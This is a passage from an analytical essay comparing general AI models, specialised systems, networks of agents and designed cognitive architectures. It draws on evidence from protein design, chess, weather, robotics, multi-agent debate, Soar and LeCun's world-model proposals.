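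On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that general models could design protein shapes and sequences using only reasoning and ordinary code. In the first laboratory experiment, GPT-6.2 designed small binders for five targets. A partner company tested 322 designs, and 35 (10.9%) bound to their intended target. Every target had at least one success, but 18 of the 35 were for the same target.

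In this experiment, specialised models supplied the amino-acid sequences for GPT-6.2's shapes and helped select which candidates to test. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026), pointed out that the success rate was lower than the 19% in the original RFdiffusion paper. OpenAI acknowledges the gap but argues that success rates depend heavily on how strictly one filters the candidates and what one counts as binding. That is true, so comparing the two percentages doesn't show which system designs better shapes. A proper test would compare shapes from GPT-6.2 and RFdiffusion using the same targets, sequence model, filter and laboratory.

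In a second experiment, the general model rewrote the sequences of existing antibodies. Of 182 new versions of small antibody fragments, 128 still bound their targets, as did 179 of 272 new versions of fragments from therapeutic antibodies. These results are impressive, although keeping an existing protein working is easier than designing a new one.

OpenAI also ran comparisons that needed no laboratory. The Japanese site oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) lists the main results.

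| Task | General model | Specialist |
|---|---|---|
| Building a protein around a fixed fragment | 43.7% (internal OpenAI model) | 27.8% (RFdiffusion) |
| Designing a protein with a given overall fold | 18.9% | 17.1% (Proteina) |
| Predicting how a small molecule fits a protein | 93% (GPT-6.2) | 50% (DiffDock-L) |

The winning score in the first row came from an internal research model, and GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion on that task. OpenAI also warns that memorised data may have raised some of the scores, and its models are still worse than specialised models at predicting a protein's complete structure from its sequence. The comparison uses the original RFdiffusion from 2023, and specialised models have also improved since then.

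In August 2026, Anthropic gave its general model Claude a set of targets and let it choose, install and run the specialised tools that protein designers already use, including a newer version of RFdiffusion. *Claude designed proteins that worked in a real lab* (Vonk, 2026) reports that two outside laboratories tested the designs and found binders for 14 of the 15 targets that gave usable results. *Has Anthropic solved the peptide-binder design problem?* (Wilke, 2026) gives the total as 354 successes out of 1,320 designs, or 27%.

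That is more than twice OpenAI's rate, but the targets and filters differed, so the gap may have little to do with the models. Horsman (2026) also notes in *Claude Definitely Didn't Solve Protein Design. That's Kind of the Point* that Claude worked from a prompt of about 30,000 tokens, in which people explained how to run such a campaign, which tools to trust and how those tools tend to fail. The campaign used 12,500 hours on high-end processors. To learn how much of the success came from Claude, one could give the same prompt and tools to a weaker language model and see how many binders it found.

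OpenAI has also tried specialising its general models. OpenAI's *accelerating life sciences research with retro biosciences* describes GPT-4b micro, a small model related to GPT-4o that was trained on proteins and information about their evolution and function. In April 2026 the company announced GPT-Rosalind, a model for biological research that is also built on a general model. On BixBench, a test of biological data analysis, OpenAI reported a score of 75.1% for GPT-Rosalind, 73.2% for the general GPT-5.4 and 55.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-Rosalind was about two points ahead of GPT-5.4, which was eighteen points ahead of Gemini, another general model. On this test, at least, a laboratory would benefit more from choosing the right general model than from specialising it. GPT-Rosalind may be more useful in ways that BixBench doesn't measure, but OpenAI has offered it only to selected customers.

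### Chess and weather

In chess, specialised systems are still far ahead. Stockfish, a free chess program, examines millions of positions per second on an ordinary computer, while a language model generates perhaps a hundred tokens in that time. OpenAI's o3 won a public tournament between general models in August 2025, and Magnus Carlsen estimated its rating at about 1,200, the level of a casual player. Stockfish is rated above 3,500. Newer general models are probably much better than o3, but the gap is enormous, and there is little practical reason to close it when a general model can run Stockfish.

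The network architecture behind language models doesn't prevent them from playing chess well. In 2024 Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a transformer, the type of network used in most language models, on ten million chess games in which the chess engine Stockfish had evaluated the moves. It reached a rating of 2,895 in fast online games against people without searching ahead. However, the trained model could only play chess.

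Weather forecasting favours specialists for another reason, which is the amount of data in each forecast. GraphCast, which DeepMind introduced in 2023, takes two snapshots of the atmosphere six hours apart and predicts the next one, then feeds that prediction back in and repeats the process to build a ten-day forecast. It learned from 39 years of records and beat the leading conventional forecast on about 90% of 1,380 measures. Each snapshot gives 227 quantities, such as temperature and wind at various heights, for roughly a million points on the globe. Even if a language model used only one token per number, it would have to generate more than 200 million tokens for every six hours of forecast.

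Breadth can still be useful within this field. Microsoft's Aurora, published in 2025, is more specialised than ChatGPT but more general than GraphCast. Its developers trained it on more than a million hours of varied weather and climate data, then fine-tuned it separately for air pollution, ocean waves, tropical cyclones and detailed weather forecasts.

### Robots

No archive of robot movements compares with the internet or the weather record. In 2025 the Toyota Research Institute carried out one of the most careful comparisons of general and specialised robot models. It trained one model on about 1,700 hours of robots handling objects in many different tasks, fine-tuned it for particular tasks, and compared it with models trained from scratch on one task each. The researchers ran about 1,800 trials on real robots and more than 47,000 in simulation, and the people judging the real trials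 didn't know which model was in control.

After fine-tuning, the broadly trained model did better than the single-task models and coped better when conditions changed. It could also learn a new task with a fifth to a third of the data. Without fine-tuning, it didn't consistently beat the single-task models, possibly because it was poor at following instructions given in words. Like BERT in 2018, it was a better starting point for specialised models but couldn't yet replace them.

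An earlier experiment suggests that size matters as well. In 2023 a large group of laboratories pooled data from many kinds of robot in a project called Open X-Embodiment. A small model trained on all the data succeeded about 50% more often, on average, than the methods that laboratories with little data had developed for their own robots. Where a laboratory had plenty of data, the small model did worse than the same network trained on that laboratory's data alone, but a much larger model trained on the pooled data beat both. The small model's weaker result looks like the negative transfer that Goldfeder and colleagues describe, and the larger model's success suggests that a bigger network can overcome it. However, the larger model had also learned from images and text on the web, so its size may not be the only reason it did better.

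### What separates the wins from the losses

| Field | Training data | Form of the task | Origin of the specialist | Who is ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programming | plentiful, easy to check | code | general model | general |
| Olympiad mathematics | plentiful, easy to check | text or formal proofs | mostly separate | general |
| Clinical questions | plentiful, hard to check | text | probably general models | disputed |
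| Protein design | large public databases | coordinates and sequences | mostly separate | varies by task |
| Chess | unlimited | very fast search | separate | specialist |
| Weather | decades of measurements | grids of numbers | separate | specialist |
| Handling objects | scarce | images and movements | separate | broad model, after fine-tuning |

The amount of data only partly explains which models do better, and it is a better guide when data are scarce. When there are few examples of a task, as in robotics, a model that has learned from other tasks has a clear advantage. Ngo expected training on individual tasks to work best where data are plentiful. Chess and weather fit that expectation, but general models lead in programming, where data are also plentiful.

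The form of the task explains more. General models do best when they can state a problem and work through it in text or code, and worst when the task requires processing huge arrays of measurements or searching millions of possibilities per second. Protein design appears to be the second kind of task, but GPT-6.2 got round the difficulty by writing programs that explored the shapes, which turned a problem about coordinates into one about code. If that works in other sciences, specialised systems could lose their advantage in fields where it now looks secure. It wouldn't help much with weather, because the knowledge is in the records and someone still has to train a network on them.

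Specialised systems made from general models tend to have short leads. o1-ioi competed in September 2024, and that December OpenAI announced o3, which easily surpassed it. A company can keep up by repeating its specialised training on each new general model, so that it benefits from general progress instead of competing with it. OpenEvidence could stay ahead of ChatGPT for years this way. The general core reading would still be right about OpenEvidence's product, but a forecast that all doctors will use the same chatbot would be wrong.

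Much of the evidence comes from interested parties. OpenAI tested its own models in programming and biology, and OpenEvidence organised the survey it won. Companies are also more likely to publicise a new general model's success than a decision to keep their old specialised software. Published comparisons therefore probably make general models look somewhat stronger than they are in everyday use.

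Where a specialised system is still better, a general model can often call it as a tool, as Claude did with RFdiffusion. If the furniture company had forty deliveries to make on Friday, its assistant could similarly send the addresses to an ordinary route planner and put the arrival times in its replies. The general model would still be at the centre of that system, but the quality of the routes would depend entirely on the planner.

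## Could general intelligence belong to a network of narrower systems instead of any single one?

On the collective reading, the system has no general model at its centre, unlike the furniture company's system, in which a general assistant calls a route planner. Large companies don't show that narrow members could produce general intelligence together, even though no single employee of an aircraft manufacturer could design and build an airliner. Each of those employees could have learned a colleague's job, and the members of a network of narrower systems would lack that breadth.

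### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

The most detailed case for collective generality comes from Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler observed that AI was reaching people as services, such as translation, speech recognition and internet search. He defined a service as a task done for a client, which may be a person or another program, and large services use smaller ones. He expected the range of services to grow until it covered practically everything, and called the result comprehensive AI services. He was arguing against a common picture of advanced AI as one agent that pursues its own goals and keeps rewriting itself to become more intelligent.

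No list of services is general, however long, because someone will eventually want something that isn't on it. Drexler's solution was to count the development of new services as a service too. Suppose the furniture company receives its first insurance claim written in Portuguese. Drexler's network would deal with it in stages:

1. Software looks for a suitable existing service. Drexler suggests describing tasks and services by lists of numbers, arranged so that similar ones are close together, which turns the search into finding the nearest neighbour. Online shops already match customers to products this way.
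2. If nothing fits, a development service adapts the nearest match or trains a new system, which takes longer and costs more the first time.
3. If no known training method works, research services look for a better one, with still more delay and expense.

The last stage requires AI that can do AI research. Drexler expected general progress in AI to lead to this, since research consists of human tasks and AI would gradually take those over. Better AI would then speed up AI development without any system having to modify itself. METR's estimate for Anthropic suggests that something like this has begun, but the AI involved is mainly Claude, a general-purpose model, whereas Drexler had imagined a variety of specialised development tools.

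In such a world, he thought, an all-purpose agent would offer "no compelling value". No job requires every skill. The agent would still have to contain the equivalent of all the services, plus a way to coordinate them, so building it as one unit would hide the complexity without reducing it. Separate systems would also be easier to test and train, because knowledge of organic chemistry, for example, hardly overlaps with knowledge of financial management.

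Drexler's services do narrow tasks, but they may have very broad knowledge. He thought a superb translator might need to know a great deal of history, chemistry and engineering, but would apply it only to translation. So a service could well be a general-purpose model with a narrow job. Drexler would then be right about how people buy and use AI, but the general intelligence would be in the model, as in the general core reading.

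### Would the services stay separate?

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah replied that services would probably come first, but that a single agent would outperform them at most tasks once someone could build one. His main reason was the success of end-to-end training, in which developers train one system from raw input to final output, so a mistake in the output can lead to changes at every stage. In a chain of separate services, information gets lost at each handover. If the furniture company's damage checker passes on only the word "cracked", the service that writes the reply can't mention that the crack runs through a screw hole. Shah noted that end-to-end systems had already overtaken hand-structured ones in computer vision and language processing.

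Drexler thought end-to-end training suited single tasks. A broad system has many unrelated inputs and outputs, so he found it implausible that reinforcement learning on one system was the best way to teach both witty conversation and driving. Language models largely avoided this difficulty by turning very different tasks into the single task of predicting the next token. In 2023 Drexler accepted that language models had significantly weakened his argument, but not decisively, because developers still adapt them to particular jobs.

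Shah later refined his position. He suggested that for each task there is some amount of data, computing power and model size above which a single end-to-end system outperforms an assembled one, and that harder tasks need more of all three. Assembled systems would therefore do the hardest tasks AI can manage at any given time, and single models would take them over later. Olympiad mathematics followed this pattern, with AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 succeeding in 2024 and general models a year later. If Shah is right, an impressive result from a large assembly of AI systems is poor evidence that such assemblies will last.

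Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agreed that services might replace people in most intellectually demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he doubted that many tasks would divide cleanly. To write his comments, he had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind and revise it as he went, and he couldn't see how to split that work between a service that understands ideas and one that writes essays. People use much the same mental abilities for most of what they do, and if many services need the same abilities, merging them would be more efficient. Barnett later made a similar argument about cost.

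Ngo's objection about coordination is probably the most damaging to the collective reading. Something has to combine the services to handle a task nobody planned for, and he thought this would take a broad understanding of the world. Whatever combined them would then be the general intelligence, and the other services would be its tools. If engineers designed the coordinator for that purpose, the system would be closer to a designed general architecture. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the coordinator out of narrow services as well. If so, they disagree about whether such a coordinator could compete with a unified one.

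In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, the economist Robin Hanson compared the dispute to an old one about companies. Marx and Engels expected firms to merge into a few giants, but most did not. A firm tends to do a job itself when the job has to fit closely with its other decisions or is hard to specify in a contract. Otherwise, smaller suppliers are usually more efficient. Hanson uses "lump" for a set of tasks that would be much less efficient if split up, and he asks how large the lumps in AI will be. He thought Drexler's critics were too quick to assume one enormous lump and had ignored long experience with businesses and software.

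By Hanson's reasoning, the furniture company can easily contract out route planning because it can specify the job exactly as turning addresses into arrival times. Replying to an upset customer is harder to separate from the company's other work, since the right answer may depend on any detail of her letter or order. The evidence since 2019 suggests that conversation, translation, programming and mathematical reasoning belong together in one system, a broader grouping than Drexler expected, while chess and weather forecasting have remained separate. This pattern looks like one general system alongside specialised tools.

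### Patchwork AGI

Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind revived the collective idea in December 2025. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they argue that AGI may first appear as a "patchwork" of agents that each fall short of AGI but have complementary skills and tools. They consider this plausible but do not predict it. They worry that most safety research assumes a single powerful system and could overlook general intelligence that emerged from many systems working together.

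The argument for a network rests on how uneven AI abilities were when it was made. Models could reason at PhD level on some problems and fail trivial ones, and most could not manage software tasks that took a person three hours. Agents differ even more than models because their developers give them different tools and control code, and code tailored to one field can make an agent worse in others. One agent's strengths may therefore fill another's gaps. Part of this evidence soon became outdated, as Anthropic's Mythos had passed the three-hour mark by May 2026. A network can add less when the best single models have fewer gaps.

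Tomašev and colleagues illustrate the idea with a financial report:

1. Agent A, the orchestrator, divides up the job.
2. Agent B searches for market news and company filings.
3. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income.
4. Agent D writes and runs code to analyse the trends.
5. Agent A combines the results into a summary.

On their account, the group can produce a financial analysis that no member could produce alone, but the members may lack only tools. With a search engine, a document reader and permission to run code, agent A could probably write the whole report, as general-purpose assistants now do. A also does the work that needs the most breadth, deciding what the report requires and interpreting the results, so a weaker A could ruin the report, while a weaker B would only miss some news articles. The example therefore fits the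 view that the group depends on one general system at least as well as the view that generality belongs to the group. It would be better evidence for a network if A were a simple program with a fixed procedure, but then the group couldn't handle an unusual request.

They argue that a leading model is far too expensive for most work, so customers will want cheap specialised agents, and developers will build routers that send each task to the most suitable one. They add that a specialist may still cost slightly less even if leading models become much cheaper. But a slight saving might not justify the work of building and maintaining the specialist. In the OpenRouter and Azure data, most companies gave all or nearly all of their work to one model.

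Agents also need ways to find and instruct one another. Tomašev and colleagues think that shared protocols may matter as much as the agents' individual skills. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol gives AI systems a standard way to connect to tools and data, and Google's Agent2Agent protocol lets agents advertise what they can do and pass tasks along. If connecting agents remains difficult, the network will stay sparse and any general intelligence will come later. If it becomes almost effortless, the network could suddenly grow complex. However, such protocols also make it easier for one general model to use many tools, so their spread doesn't favour either a network or a single system as the source of general intelligence.

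A patchwork might not even need an orchestrator, because agents could borrow or buy one another's skills. Puelma Touzel (2026), in *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine*, gives a mathematical theory of how a division of labour could start without an orchestrator. Simulated agents meet in pairs, and each chooses to go first or defer, like drivers at a narrow bridge. Each earns 4 points on average if one goes first and the other defers, compared with 2.5 if both choose at random with the best-balanced odds. Each agent has a visible record of its past choices, so one that has often gone first tends to go first again. Roles sustain themselves once the product of four quantities exceeds one: how long the records last, how well agents process what they observe, how clearly they can see one another's records, and how strong the shared conventions about roles are.

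Because the four quantities multiply, a platform could prevent roles from forming by weakening any one of them, for example by making the records harder to see. Otherwise, roles may appear one at a time or many at once, and the theory predicts that the platform's operator could tell which to expect from patterns in the records. But these agents only settle who goes first, and they acquire no new skills. The theory explains how specialists could emerge without a planner, but it doesn't explain how they could be generally intelligent together.

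### How would anyone notice?

Researchers can test a single model once its developers finish it, but a network might become general gradually, with no clear starting point. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for networks that routinely solve problems no member can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Observers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents complete, how often new combinations of agents produce new abilities, and whether some agents form stable, busy clusters. Tomašev and colleagues would still call a network that included people patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and hired humans only for narrow jobs.

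Tomašev and colleagues' criterion is weak because it compares a whole group with one member that has only its own resources. A hundred copies of a model may finish in days a job that would take one copy months. The group then meets the criterion, although it has no skill that its members lack. Tomašev and colleagues explicitly allow the agents to be copies of one model and count this as an advantage, since copies are less likely to work at cross purposes. That is reasonable for safety planning, because a large group of copies could also be dangerous. But only a group of narrow systems would show that a network can have general intelligence when none of its members does.

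### Specialists or copies?

Products that route between models mostly choose between general ones. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT used a router to send easy questions to a fast model and harder ones to a slower reasoning model. The mixed home-automation system that Kasnesis and colleagues tested also sorted requests largely by how capable a model each one needed. This can save a lot of money, but it doesn't let the system do anything that its strongest model couldn't do alone.

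In 2025, Anthropic described a team of agents for online research, in which a lead agent gave separate searches to several others that worked in parallel. Anthropic reported that the team did 90% better than a single agent on the company's own research test, but that such teams used about fifteen times as many tokens as an ordinary chat. On a separate test of web browsing, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. Since all the agents were also Claude models, much of the team's advantage probably came from doing more work.

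The best-known large team solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which had been open for roughly 90 years and asks whether the equations for a smoothly moving fluid can break down. The team proved that, under a smooth outside force, the equations can "blow up", producing infinite speeds in a finite time. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents took 88 hours. If they all ran the whole time, that is 880,000 hours of work, or about a century for one agent.

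According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), the company used "an internal model", so the 10,000 agents were apparently copies of one model and not different specialists. Some may have proposed ideas while others checked them, but any copy could presumably have done either job. The clearest specialist was Lean, which checked a formal version of the proof. The run is impressive evidence of what many copies of a general model can do, but it gives little reason to think that narrow systems could become general by joining together.

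### Teams against single models at equal cost

Teams of agents usually use more computing power than single agents, so a fair comparison has to give both the same amount. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) gave both the same number of thinking tokens to answer questions that require linking several facts. Across three families of models, single agents matched or beat the teams. Tran and Kiela explain this with the data processing inequality, a theorem implying that passing a message along can lose information about the original but never add any. An agent that can see the whole problem therefore has at least as much information about it as one that reads a message about it. They predicted that teams would catch up when a single agent makes poor use of a long text or when the team gets more computing power.

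Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of such teams and found that researchers often compare a team's answer with a single attempt by one model. Suppose $K$ agents debate for $T$ rounds, and in each round after the first they read one another's latest answers. For the same number of tokens, one model could answer the question independently

$$KT + (T-1)\,K(K-1)\,r$$

times, where $r$ is the answer's share of the combined length of question and answer. If five agents debate for two rounds and the answers are as long as the question, $r$ is one half and the formula gives $10 + 10 = 20$. The debate's fair opponent is therefore a model that answers twenty times and submits its most common answer.

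A vote among as few as five answers can be more accurate than a debate. In one of the audited studies, a single attempt was right 67.0% of the time on average, and a debate among five agents raised this to 71.5%. But a simple vote among the five agents' answers from before the debate was right 74.7% of the time. Across the audit, teams scored an average of 4.2 percentage points below single models that could sample several answers or had a matched budget.

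Debate can hurt because agents persuade one another of wrong answers as well as right ones. Suppose that in each round, an agent that is wrong has a 30% chance of being put right, and an agent that is right has a 10% chance of being misled. Accuracy then drifts towards

$$\frac{0.30}{0.30+0.10} = 75\%$$

Agents that start at 60% improve to 66% after one round, while agents that start at 90% fall to 84%. Real agents are more likely to change their answers when more of the others disagree, which this calculation leaves out. It still suggests that discussion may help weak models and harm strong ones.

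Most of this evidence concerns copies of one model, and a team of different models might do better. In 2025 Wenzhe Li and colleagues compared combining answers from several different language models with combining repeated answers from the best of them. On a test of following instructions, the repeated answers scored 6.6 points higher, because the weaker models lowered the quality of the mixture. When they chose models with different strengths and tested them on a matching mix of tasks, the mixed team did better, but only very slightly. But all of these were language models with broad abilities, not narrow systems. A decisive experiment would give a team of narrow systems and one strong general model the same budget and a set of tasks that nobody had planned for.

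Teams do have an advantage on some kinds of work. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi reports that they did better on financial research that agents could do in parallel, much like the example from Tomašev and colleagues, but worse on tasks where each step depends on the one before. Teams may also be necessary when no single agent has access to all the relevant facts. The furniture company's agent has the customer's requirements, the warehouse's agent has the stock records, and the delivery firm's agent has the locations of its lorries. They would need to communicate however intelligent they were, because the information belongs to different companies. But all three agents could be copies of the same general model, in which case the intelligence would still come from that model and the network would only supply it with facts.

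Pooling facts is also hard for groups of agents. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested a freely downloadable model on Hidden Profile, a puzzle in which each agent gets only part of the evidence and the group has to combine it to answer correctly. The debating agents did worse than agents that received messages with mismatched content, and worse than random guessing among the four options. Newer models may well do better. But the agents in a network have to work out what information the others have, request it and judge how much it matters, which would probably be harder for narrow specialists than for copies of a general model.

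## Does general intelligence need an architecture designed for it?

Supporters of a designed general architecture think a single system, like a network of agents, needs machinery to keep track of facts and decide what happens next. They think engineers will have to build it because training alone won't produce it. In *Thinking Beyond Tokens*, Qureshi, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) describe the limitations of language models as "architectural, not parametric", meaning that adding parameters won't remove them. They argue that later stages of training only refine the behaviour of a text predictor. Their remedies include persistent memory, separate reasoning modules, and combinations of neural networks with symbolic rules.

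### One decision in Soar

A cognitive architecture is a fixed set of memories and processes meant to support any kind of thinking, much as one computer design can run many programs. John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began building one of the best-known, Soar, in the early 1980s. In 2017 Laird, Rosenbloom and Christian Lebiere summarised what such architectures have in common as a "standard model of the mind", later called the Common Model of Cognition. The model has a working memory for the current situation, one long-term memory for facts and another for skills, and components for perception and movement.

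Suppose the furniture company used Soar to deal with the customer whose shelf arrived cracked and who is moving on Friday:

1. A language component translates her letter into symbols in working memory, such as "shelf cracked" and "moves Friday".
2. Soar compares these symbols with the if–then rules in its skill memory, and every rule that matches takes effect at once. One rule proposes sending a new shelf to the old address, and another proposes the new address.
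3. Further rules compare the proposals. One of them rejects any address that the customer will have left before the delivery arrives.
4. Soar selects the remaining proposal and carries it out by sending an order to the warehouse software.

Working memory has now changed, so different rules match and the cycle starts again. In the Common Model, a person completes one cycle in about 50 milliseconds.

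Soar must next decide on the refund, and it may have two proposals but no rule for choosing between them, which its designers call an impasse. Soar then treats the choice as a new problem. It can look up the refund policy, recall a similar case or simulate each option. When it finds an answer, it stores a new rule that leads straight to that answer, so the next letter of this kind causes no impasse. Soar therefore had lasting memory, planning and learning from a single case decades before critics said language models lacked them.

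But an architecture like Soar still needs someone to supply its knowledge. In the late 1990s, a Soar program that flew simulated military aircraft needed more than 5,000 rules, none of which would have helped with an unrelated task. Language models have enormous knowledge but little built-in control over how they use it. Laird and others have since connected Soar to language models to fill gaps in its knowledge. In such a system, Soar provides the memory and the order of steps, but most of the breadth comes from the language model.

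### Rules combined with neural networks

Hybrid systems divide the work between a neural network, which makes suggestions, and symbolic software, which works out what follows from them. In AlphaGeometry, the first version of Google DeepMind's geometry system, a symbolic engine derived every fact it could from the diagram. Whenever that didn't prove the theorem, a language model suggested an extra point or line, and the engine tried again. Anything the engine derived was certain to be correct, which a language model can't guarantee.

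Most respondents to AAAI's questions on reasoning expected human-level reasoning to be at least half symbolic. So far, symbolic methods have done best where people can state the rules completely. A refund program can reliably reject claims made after thirty days, but something else has to recognise that a customer who writes "the whole thing wobbles" is claiming damage. General models overtook DeepMind's hybrid systems at olympiad mathematics within a year, and they now use proof checkers and small programs as tools. This shows that symbolic software is useful to a general system, but not that it has to be built in.

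### LeCun's six modules

In a 2022 paper, "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence", Yann LeCun proposed a designed architecture whose parts mostly learn from data:

- The **perception module** estimates the current state of the world from cameras and other sensors.
- The **world model** predicts how that state would change after a possible action.
- The **cost module** scores how undesirable a state is. Engineers fix one part of it, which plays the role of pain or hunger, and another part learns to predict future costs.
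- The **short-term memory** stores past, current and predicted states with their costs.
- The **actor** searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost.
- The **configurator** adjusts the other modules for the task at hand and sets subgoals.

LeCun's main argument is that an agent can't plan without predicting the consequences of its actions. He said language models succeed because "language is easy" compared with the physical world, which is why AI can pass the bar exam but nobody has a domestic robot (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*).

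He also thinks that predicting every pixel of a video wastes effort on details nobody could foresee, such as the movement of leaves. His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, which predicts a compact summary of the next image. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, built a small version with two networks:

$$z_t = \mathrm{enc}(o_t), \qquad \hat{z}_{t+1} = \mathrm{pred}(z_t, a_t)$$

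The encoder (enc) turns the image $o_t$ into a list of numbers $z_t$. The predictor (pred) takes that list and an action $a_t$, and estimates the list for the next image. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal as $z_g$ and looks for actions that minimise $\|\hat{z}_H - z_g\|^2$, the squared distance between the final predicted state $\hat{z}_H$ and the goal. It tries many random sequences of actions, keeps the best, and tries variations on them. Prediction errors build up, so it carries out only the first few actions before taking a new image and planning again.

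During training, the encoder could make every prediction perfect by giving all images the same summary, but the predictions would be useless. Maes and colleagues prevented this by adding a second training term that forces the summaries to spread out. Their model has only 15 million parameters, and it planned up to 48 times faster than a world model built on a large pretrained vision network.

### Does the added structure help?

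Planning at several timescales helps robots a great deal. In *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), a robot arm had to match a picture of the goal. A planner with a single timescale could not move a cup, because the arm first has to reach for it, which can make the scene look less like the goal. In the improved version, an upper planner predicted rough intermediate states and a lower planner worked out the movements to reach them.

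| Method | Moving a cup | Moving a box | Opening and closing drawers |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model, one level | 0% | 0% | 30% |
| World model, two levels | 70% | 60% | 70% |
| π0.5-DROID, which takes instructions in words | 68% | 36% | not reported |

The first two rows are a fair test of design because both planners used the same lower-level model and training data. In a separate block-pushing test, enlarging the single-level planner didn't close the gap. The comparison with π0.5-DROID is less direct because that model received its goals in a different form and had learned from far more data.

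*H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) gave each level of the hierarchy its own kind of summary. In a simulated maze, a four-legged robot's success rate rose from 18% with one level to 73% with three. The higher levels kept the robot's location and dropped the position of its legs, although nobody had specified this. A fourth level did not help further, and in simulated object handling the higher levels discarded little detail. Engineers therefore still have to find out how much hierarchy suits each task.

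These experiments test only part of LeCun's proposal. A person supplied the goal each time, and none of the systems had a configurator that could switch it from moving cups to answering letters. LeCun's 2022 paper left open how a configurator would learn to break up a complicated task, although the design's generality would depend most on this module.

World models improve with scale too. In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) trained models with 22 million to 8 billion parameters on data from 12 kinds of robot. The models' prediction errors fell predictably with computing power. Those with fewer than 2 billion parameters often opened the gripper by accident and dropped the object. A world model may not need LeCun's design either. World Labs' *Atlas* (2026) is a single transformer that generates and simulates scenes from text, images, video and 3D data, and its developers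 expect it to keep improving with more computing power.

### What AMI Labs has shown

LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found Advanced Machine Intelligence (AMI) Labs, which has raised $1.03 billion, according to Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026). The forecasting site FutureSearch found that by mid-November 2026 the company had announced no products, models or benchmark results, and that its leaders expected to have nothing to sell for about five years. In September one of its vice-presidents, Michael Rabbat, said it was in a "research and building phase", in a discussion summarised in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026).

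The public evidence consists of research papers. H-JEPA is the clearest example, since all its authors list AMI as an affiliation. FutureSearch also credits AMI with the 70% result on the robot arm, but that paper lists Meta and three academic institutions instead. A year without a product is weak evidence against a long-term research programme, but it means nobody can yet compare LeCun's full design with a leading general model. AMI's chief executive, Alexandre LeBrun, has called world models and language models complementary, which is a milder position than LeCun's.

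### The abilities said to be missing

Demis Hassabis shares some of LeCun's doubts but expects a smaller change. Kahn reports that Hassabis said in January 2026 that AGI might need "one or two more breakthroughs". The gaps he listed were learning from a few examples, learning continuously, long-term memory, and better reasoning and planning. Since then, AI systems have gained these abilities in different ways.

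| Ability | Gained by training | Gained by added parts | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from a few examples | new puzzles, games and text tasks | | most physical skills |
| Long-term memory | | saved notes, searchable records, compressed histories | lasting memories in the model's own parameters |
| Continual learning | | some, through notes | steady improvement with practice |
| Planning | long tasks in programming and mathematics | outside checks and repeated attempts | dependable planning of physical actions |

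Language models can now learn a great deal from a few examples. *AGI Requires a Coordination Layer on Top of Pattern Repositories* (Chang, 2026) reports a test in which leading models were shown two sums where the minus sign meant "add", 7 − 4 = 11 and 5 − 2 = 7. Every model then gave 11 as the answer to 8 − 3. GPT-6 has succeeded at a much harder task of this kind, the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. But a model loses what it learns this way when the conversation ends, unless something stores it.

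Memory that carries over between prompts usually comes from an added part. An assistant writes notes to a file or database, and other software puts the relevant ones into a later prompt. In ARC Prize's tests, better memory software raised GPT-6's best score on the games by about 37 points. This is some of the best evidence for designed structure, because the model stayed the same. However, the structure was very modest. It stored and shortened the model's output, and the model still did the planning.

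Continual learning is furthest from being solved. Models normally keep the same parameters after release, and in an Epoch AI experiment they hardly improved at a board game with practice. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads Google's Gemini programme, said in 2026 that models still couldn't learn from experience, although he would probably have called them AGI seven years earlier.

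There is a small counterexample in robotics. *Recursive Self-Models for Efficient and Long-Horizon JEPA Planning* (2026) describes a robot arm with a "self-model", a part that learns which subgoals the arm can reach. The arm succeeded in 26 of 120 trials across six tasks before practising, and in 64 after 360 practice episodes shared among the tasks. When the researchers halved how far the arm could move in one action, it still completed 11 peg insertions, compared with 3 for a rival planner, because practice had updated the self-model. The experiment doesn't show whether the arm could keep learning new tasks for months without forgetting old ones.

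Planning in words and code used to rely on parts added to a model, but models now mostly learn it in training. In 2023 Shunyu Yao and colleagues wrapped GPT-4 in a program called Tree of Thoughts, which explored several lines of reasoning and abandoned the bad ones. On a number puzzle, this raised GPT-4's success rate from 4% to 74%. Through reinforcement learning, later reasoning models learned to try an approach, check it and start again without an outside program to direct the search.

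By May 2026 Hassabis thought AGI was possible within five years. Of the items on his list, continual learning now looks the most likely to need a breakthrough. But that breakthrough could be a new way of training the same kind of network, so his estimate doesn't imply that AGI needs an architecture designed for it.

### Byrnes's simple core

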